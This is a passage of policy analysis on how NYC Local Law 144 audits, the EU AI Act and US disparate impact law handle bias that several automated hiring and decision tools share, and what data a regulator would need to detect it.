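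New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires an independent bias audit of certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio. A researcher could compare the published audits to see whether many tools disadvantage the same group, but not whether the tools reject the same people. The audits do not have to cover age, so they could miss the penalty for older applicants that post-training appears to increase. An audit can also combine data from several employers, and the pymetrics study showed that combined data can hide gaps in individual jobs.

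The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, which it lists as high-risk uses. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027. The requirements for risk management, data governance and human oversight have not changed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly gave the EU more time.

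Even when the high-risk rules apply, they will require checks on each system separately. A developer must check its own data for bias, but nobody has to count the people whom every system rejects. The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer to addressing shared bias, because developers of the most capable models must assess risks that could spread widely through products built on them. These assessments could expose a fault in one popular base model, but they would be less likely to reveal a bias that several developers' models share, since each developer assesses only its own.

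US law can forbid a practice for its disparate impact, meaning its effect on a protected group regardless of intent. Even a company that shows a business need may lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give enforcement low priority. The order cannot repeal the employment statute in which Congress recognised disparate impact in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue. But they have to challenge a particular employer's practice, so the five employers in the example would probably face little legal risk with or without the order.

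Detecting this kind of fault requires records that link the applications one person sent to different companies. A large vendor may have them for its own clients, as pymetrics did, but only a regulator could collect them from competing vendors. The regulator would need to handle sensitive data on many people who have done nothing wrong, and it would still have to find out which rejected applicants were suitable.
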